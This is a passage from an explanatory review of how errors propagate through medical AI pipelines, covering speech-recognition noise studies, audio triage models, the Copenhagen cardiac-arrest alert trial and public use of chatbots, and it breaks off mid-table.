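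A benchmark's score also depends on which cases it includes. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the system did not under-triage the patient in any of its 128 responses on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, so a benchmark made up of only these textbook emergencies would have found no under-triage. But it under-triaged the patient in 33 responses on worsening asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood), 28 of them on asthma. Its explanations listed a slightly raised carbon dioxide level as an early warning sign, then discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

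### Early errors that later stages do not recover

An error at the first stage can affect every later one. In the chest-pain example, once the recogniser has dropped the "not", the extraction program records relief with rest, the retrieval step finds passages on stable angina, and the language model suggests a less urgent level. Each later stage has worked correctly on the input it received, and the retrieved passages make the wrong conclusion look better supported.

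*ASCENT* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in diagnosis. It divided American medical licensing questions into the steps of a consultation, such as history, examination and laboratory results, and asked models to name the suspected disorder after each step. The models saw either the correct conclusions from earlier steps, which physicians had written or checked, or their own earlier conclusions. OpenAI's o3-mini, the strongest model tested, had an F1 score of 0.72 with the correct conclusions and 0.10 with its own. It went wrong in 275 of 305 cases and recovered in none.

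Other results in the paper make it doubtful that early errors caused the whole drop. The score fell from 0.66 to 0.14 even at the first step, where there is no earlier conclusion to get wrong. Some other difference between the two versions, perhaps in the instructions or the scoring, probably accounts for much of the drop. When the team replaced the latest conclusion with a misleading one in 75 cases, o3-mini's F1 fell by no more than 0.05. The 275 also include errors at any step, even the last, after which there is no chance to recover. The 305 cases appear to be individual steps, several from each patient.

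So *ASCENT* is weak evidence that a wrong first impression always ruins the later steps. It is better evidence against using a model's score with correct notes to predict how it will do with its own notes. The team also trained another model, Qwen2.5-32B, on their data, which raised its F1 from 0.43 to 0.54 when the earlier conclusions were correct. With its own conclusions, the trained model scored 0.01, though the unexplained drop at the first step makes that figure uncertain too. It scored 0.15 when the previous conclusion was merely too vague. Choi and colleagues think training made the model rely on the content of earlier conclusions, which helps only when they are good.

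### Delay and changed versions

Accuracy benchmarks usually don't measure how long an answer takes, but in a pipeline the delays add up. Suppose there are five software stages and each is too slow for 2% of patients. If the slow responses are independent, nearly 10% of patients (1 − 0.98⁵) will have at least one. By the time the advice appears, the nurse may have chosen a triage level and called the next patient. A larger model or an extra retrieval step can raise the accuracy score but also make the answer late.

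Software changes too. For example, a supplier might improve the recogniser, and the new version might write "BP 150/90" where the old one wrote "blood pressure 150 over 90". The recogniser's score may go up, but an extraction program that relies on the old wording could miss the reading.

A steady average after an update does not rule out such problems. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) cites 32 comparisons in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. The median change in the average score was 0.7 percentage points. Scores on individual questions typically moved by nearly 7 points, but the gains and losses mostly cancelled out. The average would be the same even if all the losses were on questions about critical patients.

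Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, discuss an example from aviation, the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. According to the incident analyses they cite, the crashes resulted from two failures of integration: a change to the control software went into service without adequate review, and pilots had not been trained to counter the errors that followed.

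### Is there a general rule?

Reynolds argues that evidence for two neighbouring claims does not automatically support the claim that connects them. To check that connection, an evaluator compares the system under test, the cases, the conditions, the outcome measured, and the period or software version for both claims. Two studies of emergency care differ on almost all of these. The Bern team counted wrong words in transcripts of synthetic German speech, while the Thessaloniki team scored triage levels based on typed English descriptions, so multiplying their scores would not measure the performance of any real system.

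Reynolds gives a legal example. In one study, a model answers 90% of questions correctly when it receives the relevant texts. In another, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from an application that finds the texts itself. Neither study looked for omissions, so both figures could be true even if a fifth of the finished memos were defective because the application left out an important case.

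A harder problem remains when everything matches. Let $S$ be how ill the patient is, $D$ whether the facts are intact or damaged, and $Z$ whether the advice is right. Reynolds's formula, applied to the invented department, is

$$P(Z \mid S) = \sum_{d} P(Z \mid D=d, S)\,P(D=d \mid S)$$

The chance of right advice for a critical patient depends on how often the facts stay intact for critical patients, and on how well the language model does *for critical patients* with intact and with damaged facts. A separate test of the model usually gives only its average over all patients, $P(Z \mid D)$. In the invented department, this is 91.9% with intact facts and 69.6% with damaged ones. Using those averages for the critical group gives 0.80 × 91.9% + 0.20 × 69.6%, or about 87%, which implies about six failures instead of the actual 11.

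The formula identifies the missing measurement, which makes it more useful than a general warning that studies should match, though Reynolds accepts that existing theory of test validity already has room for this requirement. Reynolds also notes that direct evidence from the place of use can replace the chain of inference. A hospital that tests the complete system on its own patients does not need to show that a benchmark score predicts the result.

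*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a formal proof that safe components can combine into an unsafe system. It treats a system as a set of capabilities, with rules that unlock a new capability once all of its prerequisites are present. A set is safe if it can never unlock a forbidden capability. The paper's counterexample has only three capabilities and one rule, under which $u_1$ and $u_2$ together unlock the forbidden $f$. A component with only $u_1$ is safe, and so is one with only $u_2$, but the two together are not. In a hospital, for example, one program might be able to read patient records and another to send messages outside the building. Neither could leak a record alone, but the two together could.

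The theorem is correct, but its assumptions are narrow. Its rules are all-or-nothing, and the proof includes no probabilities, error rates or clinicians. It therefore does not cover the 1,000-patient example, in which the harm comes from errors being more common in one group. It shows that checking components separately cannot guarantee a safe combination, not that any particular combination is unsafe. Spera also reports that 42.6% of 900 recorded runs by software agents included a step with several joint prerequisites. The failure requires such a step, but the presence of one does not mean that the failure occurred.

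Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue more broadly, but do not prove, that components can amplify, dampen or cancel each other's effects. They imagine an employee telling a workplace support chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. One program adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines, another classifies the case as a crisis, and a remark about a stressful day leads to a formal report. Neumann and Singh do not measure how often such cascades happen. They also criticise tests of whole applications, which can detect a failure without revealing how the components produced it.

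Few researchers have tried to audit these connections. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and found 58 on AI audits that examined how parts fit together. About a third of the 58 concerned healthcare, and nearly two-thirds proposed a method instead of applying an existing one. While 69% assessed technical performance, only 10% assessed compatibility between the parts. Some, including an audit of software for detecting melanoma, presented a model's accuracy as the performance of the whole system. Davis and colleagues searched in late 2024 for work that used the word "audit", so their review leaves out newer studies and probably many clinical trials.

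### What component tests can still do

Later stages can correct errors made earlier in the chain. In the invented department, the language model was right for 33 of the 48 patients whose facts the recogniser had got wrong. The prototype by Jin and colleagues relies on this ability to correct transcription errors. A nurse who can see that a patient is grey and sweating may also reject bad advice, though people sometimes reject good advice too. The share of errors that human review removes also varies with the task. In a trial that Reynolds invents to illustrate the point, lawyers remove 37 of 38 defects from drafts on one type of request, but only 34 of 52 on another.

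Improving one component often does improve the whole system. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) presents a method for choosing each module's model that assumes overall performance never falls when a module improves, and that improving one module never harms another. These assumptions are a reasonable starting point, but they would fail for the recogniser whose new wording for blood pressure confuses the next program. Developers can check them by rerunning the whole chain after each change.

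Component tests are also much better at finding the cause of a failure. *Position* (2026), a paper on benchmarks for coding agents, points out that a full run can take hours and still leave developers unsure which part failed. In the invented department, an end-to-end test would find 11 failures among 50 critical patients. Checking the transcripts would show that seven of the failures began with facts the recogniser got wrong, so the recogniser is the first thing to fix.

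Developers can trace some faults even without knowing the right answer. *SETA* (2026) describes a method that changes an input in a way that should not affect its meaning, then checks whether each component's output stays consistent. A component that fails the check may be at fault, but the method will miss one that is consistently wrong.

Component tests cannot replace a test of the whole system. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes measuring AI systems one cognitive ability at a time, but still treats end-to-end evaluation on the actual workflow as essential before deployment.

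A component test can, however, rule a part out. Suppose the department requires the software to be right for 95% of critical patients, and the language model is right for 30% of those whose facts the recogniser loses. If the recogniser keeps the facts for 80% of critical patients, even a language model that never erred on intact facts would be right for only 0.80 × 100% + 0.20 × 30%, or 86%. The recogniser would have to keep the facts for about 93% of them, since 0.93 × 100% + 0.07 × 30% is just over 95%. Developers could find this out before designing a screen or training nurses, by testing the recogniser on recordings of critical patients and the language model on the damaged transcripts. Even a recogniser that reached 93% might not be good enough, because the calculation assumes that the language model makes no mistakes when the facts are intact.

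## What happens when transcription errors reach the language model?

A language model can repair some transcription errors from context, such as reading "oxygen mass" as "oxygen mask" in a conversation about breathing. The errors it misses tend to leave a fluent, believable sentence, as when the speech recogniser drops a "not" or writes "days" instead of "hours". In one controlled test, mild background noise raised the word error rate by less than one percentage point but doubled the number of unsafe notes.

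Two emergency physicians checked 100 notes that doctors in a teaching hospital's emergency department had dictated to speech recognition software in the first half of 2012. They found 128 errors, and 15 of the notes had at least one that could have affected the patient's care. The doctors who dictated those notes knew what they had meant and could correct the text, but in a pipeline the language model uses the transcript before anyone has read it, and the nurse may see only the model's advice.

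### The same consultation with and without noise

*Beyond WER* measures the effect of noise by putting the same consultation through the same software under different conditions. The researchers, from the University of Science and Technology of China and the company iFLYTEK, used 272 simulated consultations in English, about 52 hours in all. In these recordings people act as patients, as they do in medical school examinations. The complaints concern the lungs, heart, digestion, joints and skin, so the set resembles a clinic more than an emergency department. The test had five steps:

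1. The researchers mixed each recording with steady noise (an office, a cafeteria or traffic) and, separately, with other people talking. They did this at three levels, with the consultation 15, 10 or 5 decibels louder than the background.
2. Whisper large-v3, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, transcribed the clean and noisy versions.
3. An LLM, Qwen3-235B, turned each transcript into a structured note with safety warnings and a triage label on a three-point scale. Its instructions, output format and settings never changed.
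4. To make the reference standard, GPT-5.2 split an accurate human transcript of each consultation into separate facts. Physicians then removed invented facts and added missing ones.
5. GPT-5.2 scored each note against the reference from 1 to 5.

A note counts as unsafe if it scores 1 or 2. A score of 2 means the note has at least one major error that could plausibly increase risk, such as a missing warning sign or a wrong number. A score of 1 means it contains an invented safety-critical fact, or an error that could lead directly to dangerous under-triage or harmful action.

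The under-triage rate counts only the cases that noise adds. For consultation $i$, let $U_i^{(c)}$ be 1 if the label under condition $c$ is less urgent than the reference label, and 0 otherwise, with $c = 0$ for the clean recording. Over $M = 272$ consultations,

$$\text{UnderTriage}(c) = \frac{100}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\left[U_i^{(c)} = 1 \text{ and } U_i^{(0)} = 0\right]$$

A patient whom the system under-triages even from clean audio does not count, so the pipeline's total under-triage rate could be higher.

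These are the results for steady noise. The table counts notes in which noise added at least one false critical warning, meaning a safety-critical warning that the reference does not contain.

| Recording | WER | Same triage label as from clean audio | New false critical warning | Unsafe notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16.54% | n/a | n/a | 13.60% |
| Noise, 15 decibels | 17.25% | 93.01% | 44.12% | 27.21% |
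| Noise, 10 decibels | 18.02% | 92.65% | 46.32% | 25.74% |
| Noise, 5 decibels | 20.63% | 91.54% | 66.18% | 40.44% |

At the mildest level, the word error rate rose by 0.71 points, while the number of unsafe notes doubled from 37 to 74. Background speech did far more damage. It made 66.91% of notes unsafe at a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 decibels and 91.54% at 5 decibels, where the word error rate was 54.68%.

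The small rise in WER probably understates how much the transcripts changed. At the mildest level, the notes gained about 2.7 new factual errors for every extra word error, and one wrong word rarely spoils nearly three facts. The rise in WER is a net change, so noise may have removed some errors while creating others in worse places. LLMs can also change their output when the wording changes in harmless ways, and the test's settings would not prevent this, though they kept random variation low. The researchers could have checked for this effect by changing the same number of unimportant words in the clean transcripts and running the LLM again. Their result is strong evidence that WER is a poor predictor of the note's safety, but weaker evidence that a few misheard words caused all the new errors.

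The researchers also added the noise after recording. People in a loud room raise their voices and repeat themselves, which might help a recogniser, while pain and breathlessness would make speech harder to recognise. The doubling is therefore not an estimate of what would happen in an emergency department.

### Four kinds of error

The paper gives an example of each kind of error that it looked for.

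| Error | Spoken words | Transcript | Effect on the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost negation | The patient does not see a larger circular rash | The patient sees one | Records a symptom that the patient denied |
| Changed unit | Breathless after three or four flights of stairs | Breathless after three or four steps | Makes a mild limitation look severe |
| Changed time | Intense pain for two hours | Intense pain for two days | Hides a sudden onset and may lower the urgency |
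| Invented speech | A dull ache in the right ankle | The same ache, a question about blood in the stool, and a statement about taking metformin, a diabetes drug | Adds a symptom and a drug |

The first three each change only a word or two, and every transcript in the table reads like something a patient might say. An LLM therefore has little evidence of an error unless another part of the conversation contradicts the transcript.

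### Why the triage label held steady

In steady noise, over 90% of triage labels matched those from the clean recording, and new under-triage affected only about 3% of consultations. With people talking in the background at 15 decibels, 91.91% of labels still matched, but two-thirds of the notes were unsafe.

There are several likely reasons. A label has fewer boundaries to cross on a three-point scale than on a five-level scale such as the ESI. The label also depends on all the facts together, so an error that makes the note wrong may not change the label. Three of the four examples add or exaggerate illness, which is more likely to raise the urgency than to lower it.

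A triage label can stay the same in noise and still be wrong, because it is compared only with the label from clean audio. If the system underrates a patient's urgency both times, the labels count as a match. A hospital that checked only whether triage levels stayed the same in noise would also miss most of the damage. A false allergy or drug could remain in the record and mislead whoever treats the patient next.

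The scoring is less certain than the percentages suggest. Physicians checked the reference facts, but GPT-5.2 assigned the scores. In mild steady noise, 120 notes gained a false critical warning, but GPT-5.2 rated only 74 notes unsafe. At least 46 notes with a new false warning were therefore not rated unsafe, even though GPT-5.2's instructions reserve the lowest score for invented safety-critical facts.

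Different scoring methods can give very different failure rates for the same notes. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used 565 notes to audit three commercial products that write notes from consultations. Their software proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 passed a filter for importance. Two AI models from different families then tried to refute each of these, and 618 survived. Depending on the standard applied, between 28% and 97% of sampled notes contained a verified failure. The 13.60% and 27.21% in *Beyond WER* also depend on its scorer. The difference between them is more reliable than either figure alone, because the same model scored both sets of notes.

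### A filter that checks quotations

*Beyond WER* also presents a method meant to make the notes safer without retraining a model. The LLM drafts the note and attaches a word-for-word quotation from the transcript to each safety-relevant field. The same LLM then checks the draft and may only remove unsupported content. Finally, a simple program discards any quotation that does not appear exactly in the transcript and blanks the high-stakes fields that have no quotation left.

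When the team tested this at the loudest noise level, the share of unsafe notes fell from 40.44% to 33.46% in steady noise and from 91.54% to 70.96% with people talking.

The filter compares the note with the transcript, so it can catch statements the LLM invents but not the recogniser's errors. The sentence about seeing a circular rash would pass because those words are in the transcript, and so would the one about metformin. This may be why a third of the notes made in steady noise remained unsafe.

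Improving safety also meant losing some information. A nurse who sees an empty allergy field cannot tell whether the patient has no allergies or the software removed the answer. None of the paper's measures counts these blanks directly. The checking step takes extra time too, which matters more at triage than when writing up a clinic visit.

### Which errors matter to clinicians

Ellis and colleagues asked whether any existing transcript score does better than WER. They took 298 patient statements from 42 conversations, half of which were mock general practice appointments. The other half were real telephone calls after cataract surgery, made by an automated agent from Ufonia, the company where most of the researchers work.

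Two eye doctors compared the correct wording of each statement with its automatic transcript, using a few preceding turns of conversation as context. They judged whether someone who had only the automatic transcript would understand the patient's condition differently, and if so, whether the clinical impact was minimal or significant. They agreed on 79% of the pairs (kappa 0.54), and most disagreements were between no impact and minimal impact. They then met and settled on a single label for each pair.

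The team compared these labels with 28 automatic scores using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how similarly two scales rank the same items. Word error rate (WER) had a tau of only 0.21. The best score, from a small model that tests whether two sentences imply each other, had a tau with an absolute value of 0.42.

Transcription scores don't always reflect an error's clinical impact. In one pair, a doctor asked a patient with shallow breathing and a possible allergic reaction whether their lips were swollen or their throat was closing. The patient confirmed the lips but said "not throat", and the transcript had "not so". WER was only 12%, and BERTScore, a common measure of similarity in meaning, was 0.97 out of 1. The doctors rated the impact as significant, because a closing throat can kill and the transcript no longer ruled it out. In another pair, "feeling fine" became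 "sitting fine" in an answer about nausea. WER was 33%, and the doctors saw no impact.

Ellis and colleagues left out perfect transcripts, and the remaining pairs had an average word error rate (WER) of about 50%. Perfect transcripts have no errors and no clinical impact, so including them would have raised the correlations between WER and impact. The sample shows that WER is poor at ranking faulty transcripts by danger, but it can't be used to estimate how often a recogniser makes dangerous errors.

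The team then built an automated judge from Gemini 2.5 Pro. An optimisation program repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions, using 218 labelled pairs for training and 30 for choosing between versions. It penalised the judge most for calling a significant error harmless. On the remaining 50 pairs, the judge matched the doctors' final labels 90% of the time (kappa 0.816).

With only 50 cases, the 95% confidence interval for that kappa runs from 0.649 to 0.933. The two doctors' first answers matched the final labels in 94% and 80% of cases, but the doctors had written those labels themselves. With the same instructions, GPT-5 reached a kappa of only 0.459 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.589, so anyone who replaces Gemini needs to validate the judge again.

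An emergency department would need to validate the judge again. Its instructions class a change from "two days" to "two weeks" as minor, which may be reasonable after cataract surgery. By the same rule, the change from two hours to two days in *Beyond WER* could count as minor, though for a patient with chest pain it might affect how soon a doctor comes.

### Can a better language model make up the loss?

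People often repeat themselves, which gives an LLM a chance to correct transcription errors. Latif, Faisal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of LLM-Based Ambient Scribes for SOAP Note Generation*, put errors into transcripts of consultations and found that repetition in the conversation let LLMs recover from 38.6% of them. Reversed negations and mix-ups between medical words that sound alike were more likely to end up in the notes when nothing else in the conversation corrected them. A nurse's dictated report contains most facts only once, so it probably offers less protection against these errors than a long consultation.

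*Afrispeech-Dialog* (Sanni, Abdullahi et al., 2025) measured how transcription errors affected summaries of 20 simulated consultations in African-accented English. Whisper large-v3 transcribed the consultations with a WER of 24%. Nine LLMs summarised both the human transcripts and Whisper's, and OpenAI's o1 scored each summary against the human transcript on six criteria.

Sanni and colleagues report an average loss of 2 to 5 points out of 100, though the mean across their nine models is about 2. Llama 3.1 8B lost 7 points, GPT-4o lost 2, and Phi-3-mini gained 3. Phi-3-mini's gain from a worse transcript suggests that differences of a few points may be due to chance. Some of the six criteria, such as whether the summary is concise, also have little to do with transcription errors, so there could be a few serious mistakes despite the small average loss.

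Jung and Choi (2026) provide a cleaner comparison of LLMs in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*. They converted 1,500 written questions into synthetic speech, added noise, and transcribed the recordings with Whisper large-v3. Four LLMs then answered each question using a written passage that contained the answer. The F1 score measured how closely each reply matched the correct answer.

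| Question supplied as | Qwen2.5-7B | SOLAR-10.7B | Qwen2.5-32B | EXAONE-3.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.819 | 0.663 | 0.849 | 0.870 |
| Transcript, speech 5 decibels above noise | 0.795 | 0.636 | 0.824 | 0.839 |
| Transcript, speech 10 decibels below noise | 0.518 | 0.469 | 0.580 | 0.586 |

Each model kept about 96% of its score at the first noise level and roughly two-thirds at the second, where the recogniser got about half the characters wrong. A stronger LLM still helped, as EXAONE stayed well ahead of SOLAR throughout. But EXAONE lost a similar share of its score, because information was missing from the text.

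A single wrong character sometimes changed the meaning of a question. In one example, a question about the calendar of the Qing dynasty became one about the "first" dynasty. Korean is especially vulnerable to such errors because one syllable often carries a whole meaning. Jung and Choi found 1,206 transcripts with exactly one wrong character, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.647 on them. They also tried adding a sentence that warned the LLM of possible transcription errors and asked it to infer the original intent. This changed the average F1 by less than 0.01 for three models and lowered SOLAR's by 0.037.

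These questions were not medical, and the LLMs always had an accurate passage to work from. In a consultation, the facts themselves come through the speech recogniser, so the loss could be larger. Better recognition helps but may not remove the gap. *Benchmarking LLMs on the Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)* (2026) reports that even at a WER of about 5%, the best models did worse than they could with a perfect transcript.

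*Beyond WER* and both of these speech studies gave the LLM transcripts from Whisper large-v3, so their results may not apply to other recognisers. *A Controlled Single-Speaker Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technologies’ Speech-to-Text Function* tested eight systems on 100 narrated surgical cases. Depending on the system, 30% to 68% of transcripts had at least one clinically significant error. For four of the systems, every extra 100 words of dictation more than doubled the odds of such an error.

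### Models that take audio directly

Some newer models take the recording directly, so no information is lost in a transcript. Jung and Choi compared one, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, with a pipeline of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B, the LLM that the audio model is built on. The audio model scored 0.850 against 0.813 on clean speech, and 0.630 against 0.518 in the loudest noise. Part of that lead is unrelated to transcription, since the audio model's clean-speech score also beat the 0.819 that Qwen2.5-7B scored on the original text. But the lead tripled in the loudest noise, which suggests that direct audio does help.

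*DASHA* (2026), which extracts patients' conditions from medical conversations that mix Hindi and English, notes that removing the transcript and using audio directly stops errors from passing between stages but makes the system less modular. Developers can no longer test or replace the recogniser on its own.

Audio models also make errors. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) gives examples from voice commands in noise. The recogniser transcribed "heat down" as "feet down", which misled the LLM that received the transcript, while the audio model could often recover the intended command. But in a request for music, the audio model replaced "rap" with "rock". A similar error in a hospital might preserve the type of request but change the drug or dose. There would also be no transcript for a nurse or a quotation filter to check.

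Transcripts lose information carried in audio, such as coughing or gasping. *SpeechMedAssist* (2026) inserted coughs into patients' speech. Transcript-based pipelines missed the coughs, while the paper's audio model detected most of them and used them in its reasoning or follow-up questions.

Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tested in *CliniCAST* whether audio models use audible symptoms when they choose a triage level. GPT-5.2 wrote 25 short patient statements for each of 12 conditions, including asthma, sepsis and stroke. A speech program voiced each statement in eight voices, once plainly and once with symptoms such as wheezing, long pauses or slurring. This produced 2,400 pairs of recordings with identical words. Two respiratory specialists reviewed the material, and 14 models gave each recording an ESI level. Results for five of the models show the range.

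| Model | More urgent with symptom sounds | No change | Less urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.5% | 40.7% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.6% | 62.0% | 8.0% |
| GPT-Audio | 22.6% | 67.7% | 9.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 5.1% | 86.2% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 8.7% | 42.3% | 34.5% |

Where a row adds up to less than 100%, the remaining answers were unusable. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which beat the transcript pipeline on Korean questions, hardly responded to the symptom sounds, and Qwen2-Audio's answers usually moved in the wrong direction. Being good at recognizing words evidently does not make a model good at judging how ill a person sounds.

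The pairs have no correct triage level, so the table does not measure accuracy. "No change" may be right if the words alone already justify an urgent level, or if the sound is hoarseness from laryngitis.

In a second test, five models judged whether patients' reassuring words, such as "I feel fine", were consistent with the same symptom sounds. Gemini 3 Flash detected the conflict in 74.2% of 1,056 recordings, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 41.3% and GPT-Audio in 29.0%. Kim and colleagues call this failure "text dominance" because the models gave more weight to the words than to the distress in the voice. Across the five models, the detection rate was 97.7% for whooping cough but only 50.0% for asthma, which can worsen quickly.

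Even the weakest of these models had a chance to detect the conflict between what callers said and how they sounded, whereas an LLM given only the transcript would have only the reassuring words. But every recording in this second test contained a conflict, so a model that always answered "inconsistent" would have scored 100%. The test therefore cannot show how many healthy callers, who sound as well as they say they are, the best model would wrongly flag.

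## Does a more accurate system lead people to better decisions?

A more accurate system often does not lead people to better decisions. In Copenhagen, software that analyzed emergency calls detected more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, but showing dispatchers its alerts did not significantly improve their detection. In a British study, language models working alone named a relevant condition in 95% of cases, but members of the public using the same models did so in only about a third. Doctors who checked machine-written discharge documents removed most of the invented statements but missed most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations.

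### The Copenhagen cardiac arrest trial

When the heart stops in a cardiac arrest, every minute without chest compressions lowers the chance of survival. A dispatcher who recognises the arrest can talk the caller through compressions until the ambulance arrives. According to *To explain or not to explain?*, an analysis of the Copenhagen system, cardiac arrests make up under 1% of calls to the city's emergency line, and dispatchers identify about 75% of these arrests.

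The software was an early speech pipeline. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* describes its two stages: a neural network transcribed the call, and a classifier then predicted from the transcript whether the patient was in cardiac arrest. The dispatcher got no explanation of the result. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of the software on live calls between September 2018 and December 2019. Every second, the model recalculated the probability of an arrest from everything said so far. Once the probability passed a threshold, a conspicuous alert could appear on the dispatcher's main screen. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but if they accepted it, the protocol was to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately.

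The model processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 concerned confirmed arrests that ambulance staff had not witnessed themselves.

| | Model | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 17.8% | 55.8% |

The model identified about 83 more arrests than the dispatchers did, but it raised between four and five false alarms for every real arrest, compared with fewer than one for the dispatchers. It performed as expected in live use, with almost the same results as in an earlier test on recorded calls, where sensitivity was 84.1% and specificity 97.3%.

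But the model did not process a quarter of the 226,130 calls Copenhagen received in those 16 months, because its servers were too small for the load. Blomberg and colleagues report that the downtime affected arrests and other calls in equal proportion. If so, the system caught about 64% of all arrests (0.85 × 0.747), fewer than the dispatchers did.

To measure the effect of the alerts, the researchers randomised 5,242 calls that the model had flagged. They showed the alert in one group and suppressed it in the other, recording when it would have appeared. They then removed 4,588 calls, including 4,283 for which the national cardiac arrest registry showed no arrest. The rest included repeat calls, calls from the police, and calls where someone had already started CPR. That left 654 real arrests.

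| | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% | .15 |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes | .90 |
| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% | .47 |
| Average time to CPR instructions | 2.52 minutes | 2.48 minutes | .82 |

Dispatchers missed 22 arrests with the alert and 32 without it. Recognition was 2.6 percentage points higher with the alert, with a rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the counts, of 1.6 points worse to 6.8 points better. The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely, but a gain of several points is still possible and would matter for a condition this deadly.

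### Why the alerts changed so little

The trial had little room to show an improvement. Its planned size of 712 calls was based on an expected 10-point rise in recognition, the gap between the model and dispatchers in the earlier study. But dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests in the trial, so even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5 points. Their rate was this high partly because the trial included only calls that the model had flagged, and arrests that the model detects are often obvious to a trained nurse or paramedic too.

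Dispatchers also did not always act on the alerts. If they had, they would have recognised all 318 arrests in the alert group, because the model had flagged every one, and they would have done so about 20 seconds sooner. Seeing an alert made almost no difference to their speed. On average, they recognised an arrest 20 seconds after an alert appeared, compared with 22 seconds after a hidden alert would have appeared.

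Blomberg and colleagues think they should have trained the dispatchers more. Training might help, but the dispatchers had reasons for caution. Of the 2,581 flagged calls in the alert group, 2,122 (82%) were false alarms, and the screen showed no explanation that might have helped dispatchers tell true alarms from false ones. The trial did not test whether the false alarms made dispatchers discount the alerts.

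If dispatchers had followed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests across both groups and sent 1,519 more ambulances as part of a full cardiac arrest response, or about 28 for each extra arrest. The number of ambulances travelling with lights and sirens would have risen by 2.7%. A service with ambulances to spare might accept this, but one that often runs out would have to consider the patients left waiting longer.

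### What the trial could not measure

The trial randomised only the calls that the model flagged, so it cannot show how the software affected the other calls, which included about 167 arrests that the model missed. In routine use, dispatchers who expect an alert might be slower to suspect an arrest without one. Dispatchers in the trial did not know whether the model was running on a given call, which probably limited this effect, but they would know in a service that had openly adopted the software.

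The comparison of recognition also cannot show how false alerts affected calls, because it excluded false alarms. Excluding them kept the comparison fair, since an alert does not affect whether the patient's heart has stopped. But it also removed any call in which an alert persuaded a dispatcher to start compressions on someone who did not need them, or to spend longer on the line. The paper reports the ambulance response to false alarms, but it combines calls where dispatchers saw the alert with calls where they did not.

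The same dispatchers handled calls in both groups. Blomberg and colleagues point out that dispatchers may have learned from the alerts and then done better on calls without them, which would make the alerts' benefit look smaller than it was.

### Later trials

No later trial has answered this question for software that listens to calls. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviewed 18 studies published between January 2021 and August 2026. Two were randomised trials: the Copenhagen trial and a Swedish trial that used no speech recognition. The review left out preprints and conference papers, so it may have missed some recent work.

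Two further studies in the review examined how cardiac arrest detectors performed on past calls. In the Swedish study, the model had a sensitivity of 86% and recognised arrests after a median of 72 seconds, compared with 94 seconds for dispatchers. The Danish study examined the Copenhagen model's mistakes and found that missed arrests often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports that the patient was breathing normally, or a language barrier. Such calls are likely to mislead dispatchers too, so the software may be least useful on the calls dispatchers find hardest.

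*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish randomised trial in situations where more patients needed an ambulance than there were ambulances available. Dispatchers saw risk scores calculated from structured data and their own typed notes. Lee and colleagues report that dispatchers prioritised correctly in 68.3% of these situations with the scores and 62.5% without them, a barely significant difference (P = .047), and rate the trial as having a high risk of bias. The result may have been better than in Copenhagen because dispatchers got this decision wrong more than a third of the time without the scores, which left much more room for improvement.

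*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a Kenyan trial that enrolled 9,691 patients in 2025 and randomised clinical officers to work with or without an LLM's assistance. Treatment failed within 14 days for only 2.2% of patients with assistance and 2.0% without it, so there was very little room for improvement. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The reviewers found no sign of harm. In an emergency department, an accurate risk score changed the treatment plan for only one of 644 patients, according to ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026).

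### The public and the 95% to 34% drop

A chatbot's user has to decide what to tell it and which parts of a long answer matter, whereas an alert needs only a yes or no. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much this extra work affects people's decisions. They recruited 1,298 UK adults from the general public. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and imagined being the patient. They chose what to do on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had in mind.

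Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ respectively, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

| Who answered | Named at least one relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
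| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants using those models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

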